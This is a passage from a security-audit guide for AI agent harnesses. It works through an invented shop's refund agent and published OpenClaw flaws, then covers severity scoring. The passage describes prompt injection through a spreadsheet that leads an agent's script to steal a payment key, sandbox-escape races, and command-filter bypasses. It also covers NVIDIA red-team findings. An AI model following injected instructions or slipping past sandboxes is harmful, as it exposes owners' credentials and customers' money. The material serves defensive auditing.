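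Auditors can find such flaws by listing every field that the code uses to identify someone, along with who can change it and where the code converts it into another identifier. The conversions deserve the most attention, because one function might ignore capitalization in an email address while another doesn't, so that a block on ana@example.com misses Ana@example.com. The tester then creates two customers with the same display name, and one customer with two addresses, and uses the scripted model to request the same actions for each.

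### Checking one thing and acting on another

A check-to-use gap is a flaw in which the harness can act on something other than the thing it checked. The invented shop's refunds have one, and the auditors missed it on their first pass. They had marked I2 as "holds" for ticket sessions because the refund function compares the order, amount, currency and account in the tool call with Ben's approval. But the field called `account` contains the customer's display name. Ben's screen shows "£39 to Ana Silva", the approval stores that name, and the function that sends the money looks the name up again:

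```python
def send(approval):
    customer = customers.find_by_name(approval.account)
    payment_company.pay(customer.bank_account,
                        approval.amount,
                        approval.currency)
```

Ben approves the refund at 10:00, when only one customer is named Ana Silva. At 10:02 another customer, Dan, changes his display name to Ana Silva. When the refund runs at 10:05, the check passes because the tool call and the approval contain the same name. But `find_by_name` returns the most recently changed profile, which is Dan's, so the payment company sends the £39 to him.

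Dan needs only the name of a customer who is waiting for a refund, which he might get from an angry public review. He doesn't have to deceive the model, whose tool call is correct. The mistake could also happen without him, since a shop with 50,000 customers will have many who share a name. If the payment company's response to the first request gets lost, the retry worker calls `send` again, which repeats the lookup, so Ana could receive the first payment and Dan the second.

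This violates I2 because I2 covers the destination account as well as the amount, and Ben never saw an account. Unique names alone wouldn't fix this, because someone who broke into Ana's profile after 10:00 could change her bank details, and `send` would use the new ones.

The shop's own log would not reveal the error, because it records an approval for Ana Silva followed by a payment to Ana Silva. To demonstrate the flaw, the tester has the scripted model request the approved refund, pauses the harness before the payment, and renames a second test customer. The fake payment service then shows which bank account received the money. The auditors change the cell in their coverage table to "violated" and reread any other "holds" entry that relied on a field's name instead of its contents.

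An approval works only if what the person saw, what the system stored and what the harness did all match. In the GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested, what the person saw could differ from what the system stored, because the page could hide text from the person whose tag counted as consent. In the shop, the screen matches the stored approval, but the payment differs from both.

NixOS describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.6.5 that involved approvals for commands on the node host. The Gateway and the node could have different environments (the settings in which a program runs), and a less trusted caller could use the mismatch to exceed its permissions. For example, if two machines look for programs in different folders, the command `backup` can start the owner's backup script on one and an attacker's file on the other, and an approval that records only the command's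 text covers both.

Poor logs make such flaws hard to find afterwards. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitor and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. With logs like these, nobody could check a rule such as "this refund follows an unused approval". Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness record each approval's ID and how many times the agent has used it, in a store that the agent cannot modify. For the shop, the record would also need to include the account that received the money.

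### Tasks that keep revoked access

Administrators usually expect someone's access to end as soon as they revoke it. According to ClawBeat, the OpenClaw audit showed that long-running agents need permission checks while they work, so that a revocation also applies to tasks already in progress.

Tasks keep outdated permissions because of ordinary programming choices. A harness may copy a person's permissions into the session when the session starts, because querying the database before every tool call is slower. It may check a login when a program opens a connection, then accept everything that arrives over that connection for hours. A sub-agent may hold its own copy of a credential and keep working after the harness has stopped its parent agent.

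Suppose that at 17:00 Ben asks the invented shop's agent to search 2,000 customer records for faulty kettles. The agent reads ten records a minute. At 17:05, when it has read 50 records, Ben moves to another department and an administrator removes his access. If the harness uses a copy of Ben's permissions from 17:00, the agent will read the other 1,950 records by about 20:20. Each of those reads violates I1, which requires permission at the moment of the action.

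A requirement to enforce revocation "immediately" is hard to test, because a check in one system and the action that follows in another can't happen at the same moment. The owner can instead state a maximum delay, d. An action at time t is then acceptable only if the person had permission at some point between t − d and t. If d is one minute, Ben's agent could read about ten more records after 17:05. A one-minute delay may be acceptable for reading records of faulty kettles but not for making large payments, so d can differ between effects.

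Revoking access doesn't remove what the agent has already read. The 50 records may still be in the model's input, and the agent could quote them in its next answer to Ben. Deleting them from the conversation may not be enough either, because a server that runs a model often keeps intermediate results from earlier text in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of seven families of open-weight models in which the harness had abandoned a line of conversation and removed its text. Results left in the cache still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed all 25. The problem arises only if the server keeps a session's cache after the harness abandons part of the conversation, and Shah and Kathrotia expect it mainly in long-lived sessions.

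The business has to decide whether an approval stays valid after the approver loses that role. If Ben approves a refund at 10:00, loses his role as approver at 10:30, and the refund runs at 11:00, most businesses would honour it because he was still an approver when he made the decision. They would think differently if they had just dismissed him for approving fraudulent refunds. I2 as written permits the payment in both cases, so the owner needs a rule for cancelling approvals as well as for removing approvers.

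A scripted model works well for testing revocation. It makes one permitted call, waits while the tester removes the person's access, and makes the same call again. The tester repeats this with a sub-agent already running, with a connection already open, and with a request waiting in the retry queue, because different code may handle each case.

### Where reporters have found flaws in OpenClaw

The taxonomy by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu covers the same project more broadly. Its early snapshot from February 2026 covered 190 advisories, and the April version covers 470. The table shows the number and share of advisories in each category.

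| Part of the system | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Input from messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Policy on running commands | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Dispatch of tool calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| The model's context window | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
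| Host operating system | 0 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

These categories group flaws by where they occur, while the audit's four patterns group them by how they work, so a single pattern can appear in several rows. The changeable usernames belong under messaging channels, but a permission that widens between steps could be in the Gateway, the tool dispatch or the communication between agents. Only one advisory is about communication between agents, although problems with multi-step requests were among the audit's main findings. The taxonomy paper attributes the low count to that part of the system being new, not to a lack of risk. The audit's finding is consistent with that explanation, but some flaws in multi-step requests may also be in the Gateway's row.

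The taxonomy and the audit seem to point to the same underlying cause. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw mostly enforced trust separately in each layer and at each function call, instead of through a unified policy. Every programmer who adds a call under this design has to remember who is asking and which name identifies them, and any of the four patterns can begin when one programmer forgets.

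Failures in separate decisions can also combine. The taxonomy describes three advisories of moderate or high severity whose flaws together let an attacker go from a model's tool call to running code on the host without logging in. The audit's 16 medium findings could in principle combine similarly, so the lack of a critical rating doesn't rule out a critical attack.

Of the 121 Gateway advisories, 54 (45%) were rated high or critical, compared with two of the audit's 24 vulnerabilities (8%). Some of this difference may reflect improvement, since the maintainers had repaired many flaws by the time of the audit. But the Gateway also had more high or critical flaws than any other part of OpenClaw, and different raters may have applied different standards.

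### How far the findings apply to other agents

OpenClaw dominates the public record partly because so many people examined it. AISLE, a security firm, reported that its AI-based analyser had found 15 of the first 73 published vulnerabilities (21%), more than any other source, so one firm with different interests could have noticeably changed the early statistics. The category shares were also unstable. Command policy was the largest category in February but third by April, even though reporters had filed another 31 advisories about it. An auditor using these figures to decide where to look first would have chosen differently in April than in February.

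Some of OpenClaw's flaws are particular to its design. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* says that OpenClaw's security model originally assumed a trusted local environment, but people soon deployed it in settings where that assumption didn't hold. OpenClaw also supports 15 messaging platforms, so it has far more identifiers to reconcile than most business software. The invented shop accepts tickets only through one web form, so it could not mistake a WhatsApp group for a customer. A company that builds its agent for strangers from the start may make fewer mistakes about trust between users, though it may well make others.

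The same mechanisms appear in unrelated products, which suggests that they are common even if their frequencies differ. Two of the causes Eykholt and colleagues identified, overly broad user consent and trust in commands from an internal service, also gave an attacker's request more authority than the attacker had. The 48 cases of authority collapse came from several memory systems and models. Check-to-use gaps are also a familiar problem in operating systems and databases, and nothing about a language model would make them rarer.

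Products that reuse OpenClaw's code are weaker evidence of a recurring pattern, because ten products that inherit the same faulty function reflect only one programmer's mistake. 360's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* confirmed 23 vulnerabilities across OpenClaw and ten derivative products, and it discusses how security flaws spread when developers build on existing code. Inherited flaws still matter to the products' users. Microsoft Autopilot is built on OpenClaw, according to OpenClaw's blog, and other companies may follow. Anyone auditing such a product should find out which OpenClaw release it started from and whether it includes the fixes for the 24 vulnerabilities, since a fix in OpenClaw does not reach a copy until somebody merges it.

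## Recurring findings in command execution, files, network access and secrets

Permission checks limit what an agent may do on someone's behalf. If the agent can run code, that code may be able to read the harness's credentials and use them to bypass the checks. So when auditors find a tool that runs code, they look at which files, network hosts and secrets the code can reach.

### Four weaknesses that NVIDIA kept finding

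NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months assessing agents, from simple interactive coding tools to assistants that run continuously. Most of the agents took requests through a chat service. NVIDIA's July 2026 post *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four weaknesses that the team typically found in the agents it could exploit, regardless of framework or harness.

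| Weakness | What the team found | Recommended control |
|---|---|---|
| No access control on the agent | Agents that held individual employees' credentials and answered anyone on the internal network | Let only named users reach the agent, and match its permissions to those of the person using it |
| Tools that run arbitrary code | General command tools with weak protection, such as a list of permitted commands or a second model acting as judge | Avoid command-line tools where possible; otherwise permit very few commands and run them in isolation |
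| No limits on outgoing connections | Environments from which the testers could open a direct connection to their own machines | Block every connection except those the task needs, using controls that the agent cannot change |
| Secrets in plain text | Tokens in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables | Keep secrets in a separate manager; if a task needs a credential, issue a narrow, short-lived one and revoke it afterwards |

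NVIDIA calls the first weakness the most common but gives no counts, so we can't estimate from its list how many agents have each one. The chatbot platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested had the last three weaknesses together, so that combination also occurs outside the agents NVIDIA saw.

NVIDIA's testers found that agents were much harder to attack when they ignored unauthorised users. The invented shop can't use this defence, because anyone can open a ticket. It relies instead on NVIDIA's other recommendation, to give the agent only the permissions of the person using it, which I1 already requires.

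An agent with no command tool may still be able to run code if it can write files, because it could change one that another program later executes, such as a startup file or a tool's configuration. NVIDIA therefore recommends that agents write only to a workspace whose files are never executed. The shop's I4 lets scripts write only in the workspace, but it doesn't restrict what other programs do with the files there. If the nightly summary loaded its settings from the workspace, a script could obey I4 and still control a program outside the sandbox.

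### How the shop could lose its payment key

In the auditors' coverage table, the cell for I4 and the spreadsheet sub-agent still reads "not examined". They now open the function that runs its scripts:

```python
def run_script(path, workspace):
    return subprocess.run(["python", path], cwd=workspace,
                          capture_output=True, text=True)
```

In the shop's trust model, a sandbox is the enforcement point for I4, but this function doesn't use one. Setting `cwd=workspace` only chooses the folder in which the script starts. It doesn't confine the script to the workspace, as the programmer thought it would. The script can read and write any file that the harness's account can, and connect to any host.

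It also inherits the harness's environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. One of them is the payment key. Programmers often store secrets this way to keep them off the disk, and NVIDIA considers the practice reasonable when only the owner's code runs in that environment. The shop doesn't meet that condition because the model writes some of the code.

Suppose a supplier sends a spreadsheet with an instruction hidden in one of its cells, and Ana attaches it to a ticket. The harness copies the text into the model's input. The model follows the instruction and adds a few lines to the script it is writing. When the harness runs the script, those lines read the payment key and send it to the attacker's server. The attacker can then call the payment company directly. I2 doesn't prevent this, because it covers only refunds that the harness executes.

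The auditors can demonstrate the flaw without a hostile spreadsheet. They give a test copy of the harness a made-up key and have the scripted model request to run a script that lists the variables, files and hosts it can reach. If the key appears in the output, the auditors have a finding.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) measured separate steps of such an attack on QClaw, an agent derived from OpenClaw. Of 205 attacks of all kinds, 113 succeeded (55%), but the rate was higher for stealing credentials (12 of 14, or 86%) and for sending data out (80%). With only 14 attempts, the true rate for stealing credentials could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. Because these were separate attempts, the rates can't be multiplied to estimate how often a whole chain would work. The paper concludes that QClaw's main problem was exposed information, weakly protected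 credentials and open routes for sending data out, more than a failure to keep intruders out.

### Which control breaks the chain

The attack on the shop needs hostile text, a way to run code, an accessible secret and a way to send that secret out. Removing any one of these stops the attack as described, but an attacker may have another way to attack. The table compares four controls, each applied alone.

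| Only this control is in place | A script sends the key to the attacker's server | The agent puts the key in a reply | The agent requests a wrongful refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither scripts nor the model can reach the key | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |
| Scripts connect only to listed hosts | Blocked, unless a listed host forwards data | Possible | Possible |
| A filter checks the text of commands | Sometimes blocked | Sometimes blocked | Possible |
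| The refund function enforces I1 and I2 | Possible | Possible | Blocked |

When an agent's owners had restricted its outgoing connections, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent. This made them slower and their attacks less reliable, but they could still often persuade the agent to reveal credentials in the chat. In the shop, a script could print the payment key, the harness would return the output to the model, and the model could include the key in a reply. An attacker who had opened the ticket would then receive the key by email. Neither I3 nor I4's rule about connections forbids this, just as neither forbids a script from copying the key into the workspace.

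To stop the theft, the shop therefore has to keep the key away from both the scripts and the model. It could hold the key in a separate process that accepts only refund requests and checks each one. I4 should also state that scripts receive no credentials in any form. The auditors had already suggested that scripts read only the workspace and the ticket's attachments, but a programmer could reasonably say that an environment variable isn't a file.

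The harness can keep Carol's customer record out of Ana's session, as I3 requires, but the agent must read Ana's own record to answer her, so the shop must control where that record can go. Scripts should connect only to listed hosts, and the mail function should send only to the address on Ana's account. The shop should also check the list for services that store files for anyone or make requests on a caller's behalf, because either kind gives an attacker a way around the list, as OpenAI's package service did in July 2026.

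### Why filtering commands by their text is weak

Many harnesses let the model write a command as a line of text, which a filter compares with a list before the harness passes it to the shell, the program that interprets commands and starts other programs. The filter checks the text as the model wrote it, but the shell changes that text before running the command, for example by removing quotation marks and replacing variable names with their values. In the harmless command `echo $HOME`, the shell replaces `$HOME` with the path of the user's home folder, which appears nowhere in the original text. To predict what will run, a filter would have to reproduce everything the shell does, including its use of values that exist only on that machine.

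*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* attributes the many advisories about OpenClaw's command policy to a single assumption, that a command's text reveals what it will do. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a 2026 survey of 11 open-source agents, found that 10 left the step between the model's command and the shell exploitable. Some had a faulty filter, while others had no filter or let users turn off the sandbox.

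Even a filter that interpreted command text perfectly could not determine what a permitted program would do once it ran. Coding agents need to run tests and install packages, so a model that reviews their commands tends to approve both. But a test or package can contain any code, and NVIDIA treats these commands as equivalent to arbitrary execution when an attacker controls the input. The developers of the GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested had built their list of permitted commands from those that agents often used in benchmark evaluations. This is a good way to find useful commands, but it does little to establish whether they are safe.

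A filter can still catch accidents and reduce the number of approvals people have to give, but the auditors shouldn't name it as the enforcement point for I4. The sandbox has to limit what a command can reach even when the filter misreads it.

The shop's `run_script` correctly passes the program's name and the file's name as separate items, much like a parameterised database query, so no shell interprets them. But this doesn't limit what the script does once it starts.

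### The Claw Chain flaws

In April 2026, the data-security company Cyera reported four flaws to OpenClaw's maintainers and published them on 15 May, after they were fixed. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) explains how an attacker could combine the flaws.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Score published by Cyera | Rating in OpenClaw's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write race (CVE-2026-44112) | Write files outside the sandbox's folder | 9.6, critical | Medium |
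| Command filter mismatch (CVE-2026-44115) | Read environment variables, such as keys, through a command that looked safe | 8.8, high | Medium |
| Ownership flag (CVE-2026-44118) | Act as the owner from another process on the same machine | 7.8, high | High |
| Read race (CVE-2026-44113) | Read files outside the sandbox's folder | 7.7, high | Medium |

The two races are in the code that moves files between OpenClaw and a sandbox called OpenShell. Both are check-to-use gaps, like the one that sent Ana's refund to Dan. The code checked that a path led into the permitted folder, then used the path again to read or write the file. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace part of the path with a symbolic link to somewhere else on the host.

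The filter flaw is an example of the mismatch between filter and shell. According to GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026), a public copy of the maintainers' advisory, the approved text could look safer than what the shell would evaluate. The ownership flaw is an identity error, because OpenClaw accepted a program's own claim that it was acting for the owner. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry, the fixed version issues separate login tokens to owners and others and uses only the token to decide whether a program is acting for the owner.

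Cyera's chain assumes that a malicious plugin or an injection already has code running inside the sandbox. The attacker uses the read race and the filter flaw to collect secrets, then the ownership flag to control OpenClaw's configuration and scheduled jobs, and finally the write race to leave a backdoor on the host. The chain shows that OpenClaw's sandbox would not have contained hostile code, but not how easily an outsider could get code into it. Cyera adds that each step would look like normal agent behaviour to conventional monitoring.

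### Two scores for the same flaw

Two severity ratings of the write race differ widely. Both use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a fixed set of answers about an attack into a score from 0 to 10. OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 5.3. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), the official record from the firm that assigned the CVE number, gives 9.6.

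Three answers account for the whole difference between 5.3 and 9.6. Rating the attack as easy instead of difficult raises the score from 5.3 to 6.5. Also counting harm beyond the flawed component raises it to 7.7. Adding a serious loss of availability, meaning that the attacker could stop the system from working, raises it to 9.6.

The advisory is more convincing on difficulty, since the attacker has to win a race, although code that can retry automatically may well win one eventually. On reach, VulnCheck's assessment is stronger because the flaw lets a write leave the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) preserves VulnCheck's 6 May score of 6.0 under CVSS version 4.0, which VulnCheck had raised to 8.4 by 13 May. An operator who sorted updates by score could have put this one near the top or the middle of the list, depending on the database and the week. On 7 May, the US cybersecurity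 agency CISA noted no exploitation of the flaw.

### How the fixes arrived

The maintainers had fixed a similar flaw before Cyera's report. Averlon's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* describes a read race, found by another security group, in which OpenClaw checked a path and then read the file in a separate step. Version 2026.3.31 fixed it at the end of March, but the OpenShell code still had races in both reading and writing. The maintainers removed those in version 2026.4.22, which also fixed the other two Claw Chain flaws. Cyera dates these fixes to 23 April. For about three weeks, an operator who had installed the March release might reasonably have believed that sandboxed code could no longer exploit this kind of race.

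The maintainers rated the March flaw critical (9.4) and the April read race medium (6.8 under CVSS 4.0). Both let an attacker read files outside the sandbox, so the difference in scores is hard to explain from the published descriptions.

OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) describes the April fix for file reads. OpenClaw now opens the file and then checks the opened file, so changing the path afterwards has no effect. For writes, it checks the true destination and refuses symbolic links. The command filter needed another fix within a month. GitLab lists a flaw, fixed in version 2026.5.18, in which a value that looked like a harmless argument could become a file name after the shell processed it.

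### Code defects, unsafe defaults and deployment errors

Only OpenClaw's maintainers could fix the Claw Chain flaws. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* points out that even deployments hardened with NemoClaw, NVIDIA's platform for running OpenClaw in businesses, would have been vulnerable before the patch, because the flaws were in OpenClaw's own sandbox code.

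Operators had to install the patch themselves. The Next Web reported that a significant share of installations ran older versions, and that since at least February attackers had been targeting known flaws in releases before 2026.1.30. Cyera cites two internet scans from May that found about 65,000 and 180,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw servers. The scans probably overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together, and some of these servers may require a login or run a patched version. Leaving an unprotected server on the public internet is a deployment error that changes to the sandbox code can't fix.

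Whoever ships the software is responsible for its unsafe defaults. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* counts 16 high or critical advisories about the container boundary and explains that OpenClaw never enforced isolation itself, so the sandbox was only as strong as each operator's container configuration. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) argues that such protections should be defaults adapted to the task instead of optional advice for users. Strict defaults would protect the many people who never open the settings page. They can also get in the way of useful work, and some people will switch them off, but those people would at least have made a decision about the protection.

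Some findings are the responsibility of both the operator and the software's maintainers. GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026) concerns a setting in which operators list programs that OpenClaw may treat as safe. If an operator added a program for which OpenClaw had no specific rules, OpenClaw applied permissive general rules, which could let a programming-language interpreter run any code included in the command. The advisory accurately limits the impact to installations with unusual or mistaken settings. But if OpenClaw had refused to treat the program as safe until somebody wrote rules for it, the operator's mistake would have caused an error message instead of a vulnerability. An auditor would report the setting to the operator and the permissive fallback to the maintainers.

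Auditors should also check the defaults on a fresh installation. According to GitLab's entry for an OpenClaw flaw fixed in version 2026.2.14, default settings did not trigger the flaw because commands ran in the sandbox, but OpenClaw's trust model describes the sandbox as off by default. The two statements may refer to different versions or to two settings that interact. A short test would show whether a new user's commands run in the sandbox.

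The fault in the invented shop is in its own `run_script`, so its programmers have to fix it. If the harness provider had supplied a working sandbox but left it switched off, the shop would turn it on and ask the provider to change the default. In either case, the shop should also replace the payment key, as Cyera advises OpenClaw's operators to do with their credentials, because any script run since the function went live could have copied the key.

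## Confirming, rating and reporting findings

The invented shop's auditors have collected odd transcripts, scanner alarms and functions that look wrong. Before reporting any of these, they must show that it is a real violation, estimate how serious it is, and describe it so that a programmer can act on it.

### From suspicion to finding

Auditors can confirm a suspicion in four steps:

- Name the invariant. "The refund code looks customers up by name" only describes the code. "I2 fails because a refund can go to an account that Ben never approved" is a claim somebody can test.
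- State the attacker's starting position, meaning everything he has before the attack begins, such as a customer account, a login token or code already running in the sandbox.
- Reproduce the effect on one recorded commit (a saved version of the code with its own identifier), starting from a clean state, and add a control run without the attack.
- Check the trust model. The attacker must end up with something that it denies him.

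A suspicion that the auditors can't reproduce stays in their notes as unconfirmed, along with the version they tried.

The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes an Oasis Security report that states its assumptions clearly. A developer runs OpenClaw on a laptop, with a Gateway that requires a password and accepts connections only from the same machine. The attacker has only a web page that the developer visits. A script on that page connected to the Gateway from inside the browser and guessed passwords, which worked because the Gateway didn't limit attempts from the local machine. The script then registered as a trusted device, which the Gateway approved without asking the user. The attack needed no plugins, and the maintainers released a fix within 24 hours.

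The access an attacker needs to start with is less clear for three later flaws, which The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists with scores of 8.4 to 8.8. One was in the list of folders that OpenClaw would not share with a sandbox. The list included the folder that holds a user's SSH keys but not `/home`, which contains it. Chinmohan Nayak, who found the flaws, says an outsider can use them to run code on the host by sending a WhatsApp message. The maintainers say the practical impact depends on the operator's configuration and on whether less trusted input can reach the affected code.

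Both statements could be true. The maintainers' sentence also appears word for word in their advisory for a different flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026), so operators learn little about either flaw from it. An auditor could test Nayak's claim by sending a message to a fresh installation of an affected version from a WhatsApp account the owner has never approved. If the attack failed, the auditor would change one setting at a time until it worked, and list the necessary settings as preconditions.

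### OpenClaw's invalid reports

From 10 January to 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports through GitHub. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. Of the 109 reports rated critical, they published 14 and closed 95 (87%). If both counts cover the same period, the maintainers closed about 54% of the reports not rated critical.

OpenClaw's founder gives examples of the invalid claims. One was "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, the ability to run code on someone else's machine). Others were that plugins execute code, that a dangerous optional mode is dangerous, and that someone who already has the login token can do harm. The last claim is invalid because the token already gives its holder that authority. By contrast, the ClawJacked script had no such access and had to guess the password.

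The maintainers wrote the validity rules, judged the reports under them, and published the totals. GitHub normally keeps closed reports private, so outsiders can't check the decisions. The 87% would also overstate the share of critical reports that were invalid if the maintainers lowered the ratings of some valid reports before publishing them but left the invalid reports' ratings unchanged. The claim about running commands is also more reasonable when a stranger's email triggers the command, given OpenClaw's permissive defaults.

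An independent reviewer could classify a random sample of the 95 reports twice, once under OpenClaw's rules and once by whether a user with default settings would suffer harm. But even if a third of the 95 turned out to be real, 58% of the critical reports would still be invalid. Other projects also struggle with invalid reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January after receiving many reports that named real functions but contained nothing exploitable. Asking for a reproduction is a good defence, because a report can sound expert without containing a working attack.

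### What a severity score measures

Severity combines the harm an attack does with how easy it is to carry out. Most of the ratings in OpenClaw's advisories use CVSS, which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. Under version 4.0, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), an analyst answers eleven questions to calculate a base score. Five cover how easy the attack is: where the attacker must be, whether they have to defeat a security mechanism, whether the attack depends on conditions outside their control, what access they need beforehand, and whether another person has to do something. The other six cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in other systems. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

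CVSS scores are based on expert opinion. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the system's developers sorted 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups, and the developers used these comparisons to rank the groups with the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players. Five people then marked the boundaries between the severity levels, and the developers averaged their answers. The difference between 6.9, which is rated medium, and 7.0, which is rated high, is therefore mostly a convention.

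A base score describes the flaw in general, not the risk to a particular installation. If an attack needs a certain setting, the analyst assumes the setting is on. A high base score therefore couldn't settle the dispute over the WhatsApp attack. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that users adjust base scores for current threats and their own environment.

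The analyst should count only harm that they are confident the attacker can cause. In one user guide example, a web server reveals its administrator's password to a remote attacker. The analyst counts a loss of confidentiality but not control of the server, because nobody has shown that the attacker can reach a place to log in. By the same rule, if the payment company accepts the invented shop's stolen payment key from any internet address, the auditors can also count the money an attacker could take.

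FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, a short code that records each answer. In the 2023 guide, the vector for the password example records a loss of availability and no loss of confidentiality, which contradicts the text. Readers can spot this error because the guide includes the vector. By contrast, The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) gives the score of one Claw Chain flaw as "9.6/6.3", without the vectors that would explain the difference.

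### The refund defect as a finding

The invented shop's auditors might report the refund that went to Dan like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | A customer can receive another customer's refund by copying her display name |
| Invariant | I2: every refund is exactly the one that Ben approved |
| Version | Commit 7c1e4b2, default settings |
| Preconditions | The attacker has an ordinary customer account and knows the display name of someone whose refund is approved but unpaid |
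| Path | The approval stores a display name. When the harness pays the refund, `send` looks up that name, and `find_by_name` returns the most recently changed profile |
| Reproduction | Create two test customers with different names and bank accounts. Approve a £39 refund for the first. Have the scripted model request it, and pause the harness before payment. Give the second customer the first one's name, then resume. The fake payment service records £39 to the second customer's account. Without the name change, the first customer receives the money |
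| Impact | The attacker takes one approved refund per attack, and the shop's log shows a correct payment. Two customers with the same name could trigger the error by accident |
| Rating | High: base score 8.2 under CVSS 4.0 (AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N) |
| Recommendation | Store the destination bank account in the approval, show it to Ben, and pay only that account. Until then, pay refunds by hand |

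Each finding's title states its effect, so a manager who reads only the titles will understand the problem. A programmer can follow the reproduction steps without help from the auditors, who will need the same steps to test the fix.

The auditors chose AT:P because a refund must already be waiting, and UI:N because nobody else has to act once Ben has approved the refund and Dan changes his name. They chose PR:N because Dan needs no prior access. He does need an account, but FIRST generally doesn't count accounts that attackers can create themselves. If the shop checked every new customer by hand, the auditors would choose PR:L, and the score would fall to 6.0, which is medium.

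GCVE's record of CVE-2026-53854 has that vector and score. It describes an OpenClaw flaw in which someone writing through one channel could inherit owner permissions from another. The record lists the affected versions, the type of weakness and a temporary workaround, and the maintainers' advisory explains how the flaw fits their trust model. The record contains no reproduction steps. Omitting them is reasonable in a public notice, which attackers also read, but the owner's copy of an audit report needs them.

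### What the score leaves out

Suppose the hostile delivery note makes the agent send Carol's phone number to the courier in one attempt out of 20. CVSS's attack complexity metric explicitly excludes the number of attempts. The attack requirements metric covers attacks that succeed only occasionally, but its only values are "none" and "present". An attack that works once in 20 attempts can therefore have the same score as one that works once in 20,000.

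If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 60 tickets has a 95% chance of exploiting the first flaw and a 0.3% chance of exploiting the second. The auditors should report the measured rate next to the score, along with anything that limits the number of attempts. If the shop accepted three tickets a day from each account, an attacker with one account would need 20 days to send all 60.

CVSS also rates each flaw separately. For example, the four Claw Chain flaws have their own scores, none of which shows that an attacker could combine them to get from code inside the sandbox to a backdoor on the host. FIRST offers guidance for such chains, though not a formal metric. If one flaw provides what the next one needs, the analyst can score the chain by combining the easiest conditions of attack with the most serious impact. In FIRST's example, a remote flaw with little impact lets an attacker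 run code as a local user, and a second flaw gives local users complete control, so the chain rates as a remote attack with complete control. The analyst should also list each flaw with its own score so that readers can see what the chain depends on.

The shop's findings also form a chain. Dan can quote other people's order numbers and learn their names from the error messages the agent repeats. He can then copy those names until he finds a customer with a refund waiting. If the payment company's response gets lost, the retry worker may pay him again. The error message reveals only a name, but in this chain it means Dan doesn't need to know in advance whose refund is waiting.

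### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March, and Spektion, a security vendor, still described it as version 0.8 in mid-2026. The system starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

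AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, contact with other agents, and self-modification. T is 0.5 if nobody knows of a working exploit, 0.97 if one exists, and 1 if attackers are using it. M ranges from 1 for weak mitigations to 0.67 for strong ones.

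OWASP reasons that a flaw does more harm in an agent that can act on what it finds. A passive reporting tool might expose a database, but an agent could also read the data and email it to a competitor. When most of a score comes from the ten factors, OWASP advises owners to reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because a patch alone would leave much of the risk in place. CVSS has no equivalent to this sensible advice.

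The refund defect shows a weakness in the formula. If an assessor gives the shop's agent 6 out of 10 on the factors, the score is 8.2 + 1.8 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 9.2. The rating rises from high to critical even though the model's tool call was correct and the same flaw would do the same harm in an ordinary web shop. OWASP's worked examples often give a factor zero when it plays no part in the attack, and scored that way, the defect might stay close to 8.2. But the scoring guide defines the factors as properties of the agent, so two careful assessors could reach different severity levels.

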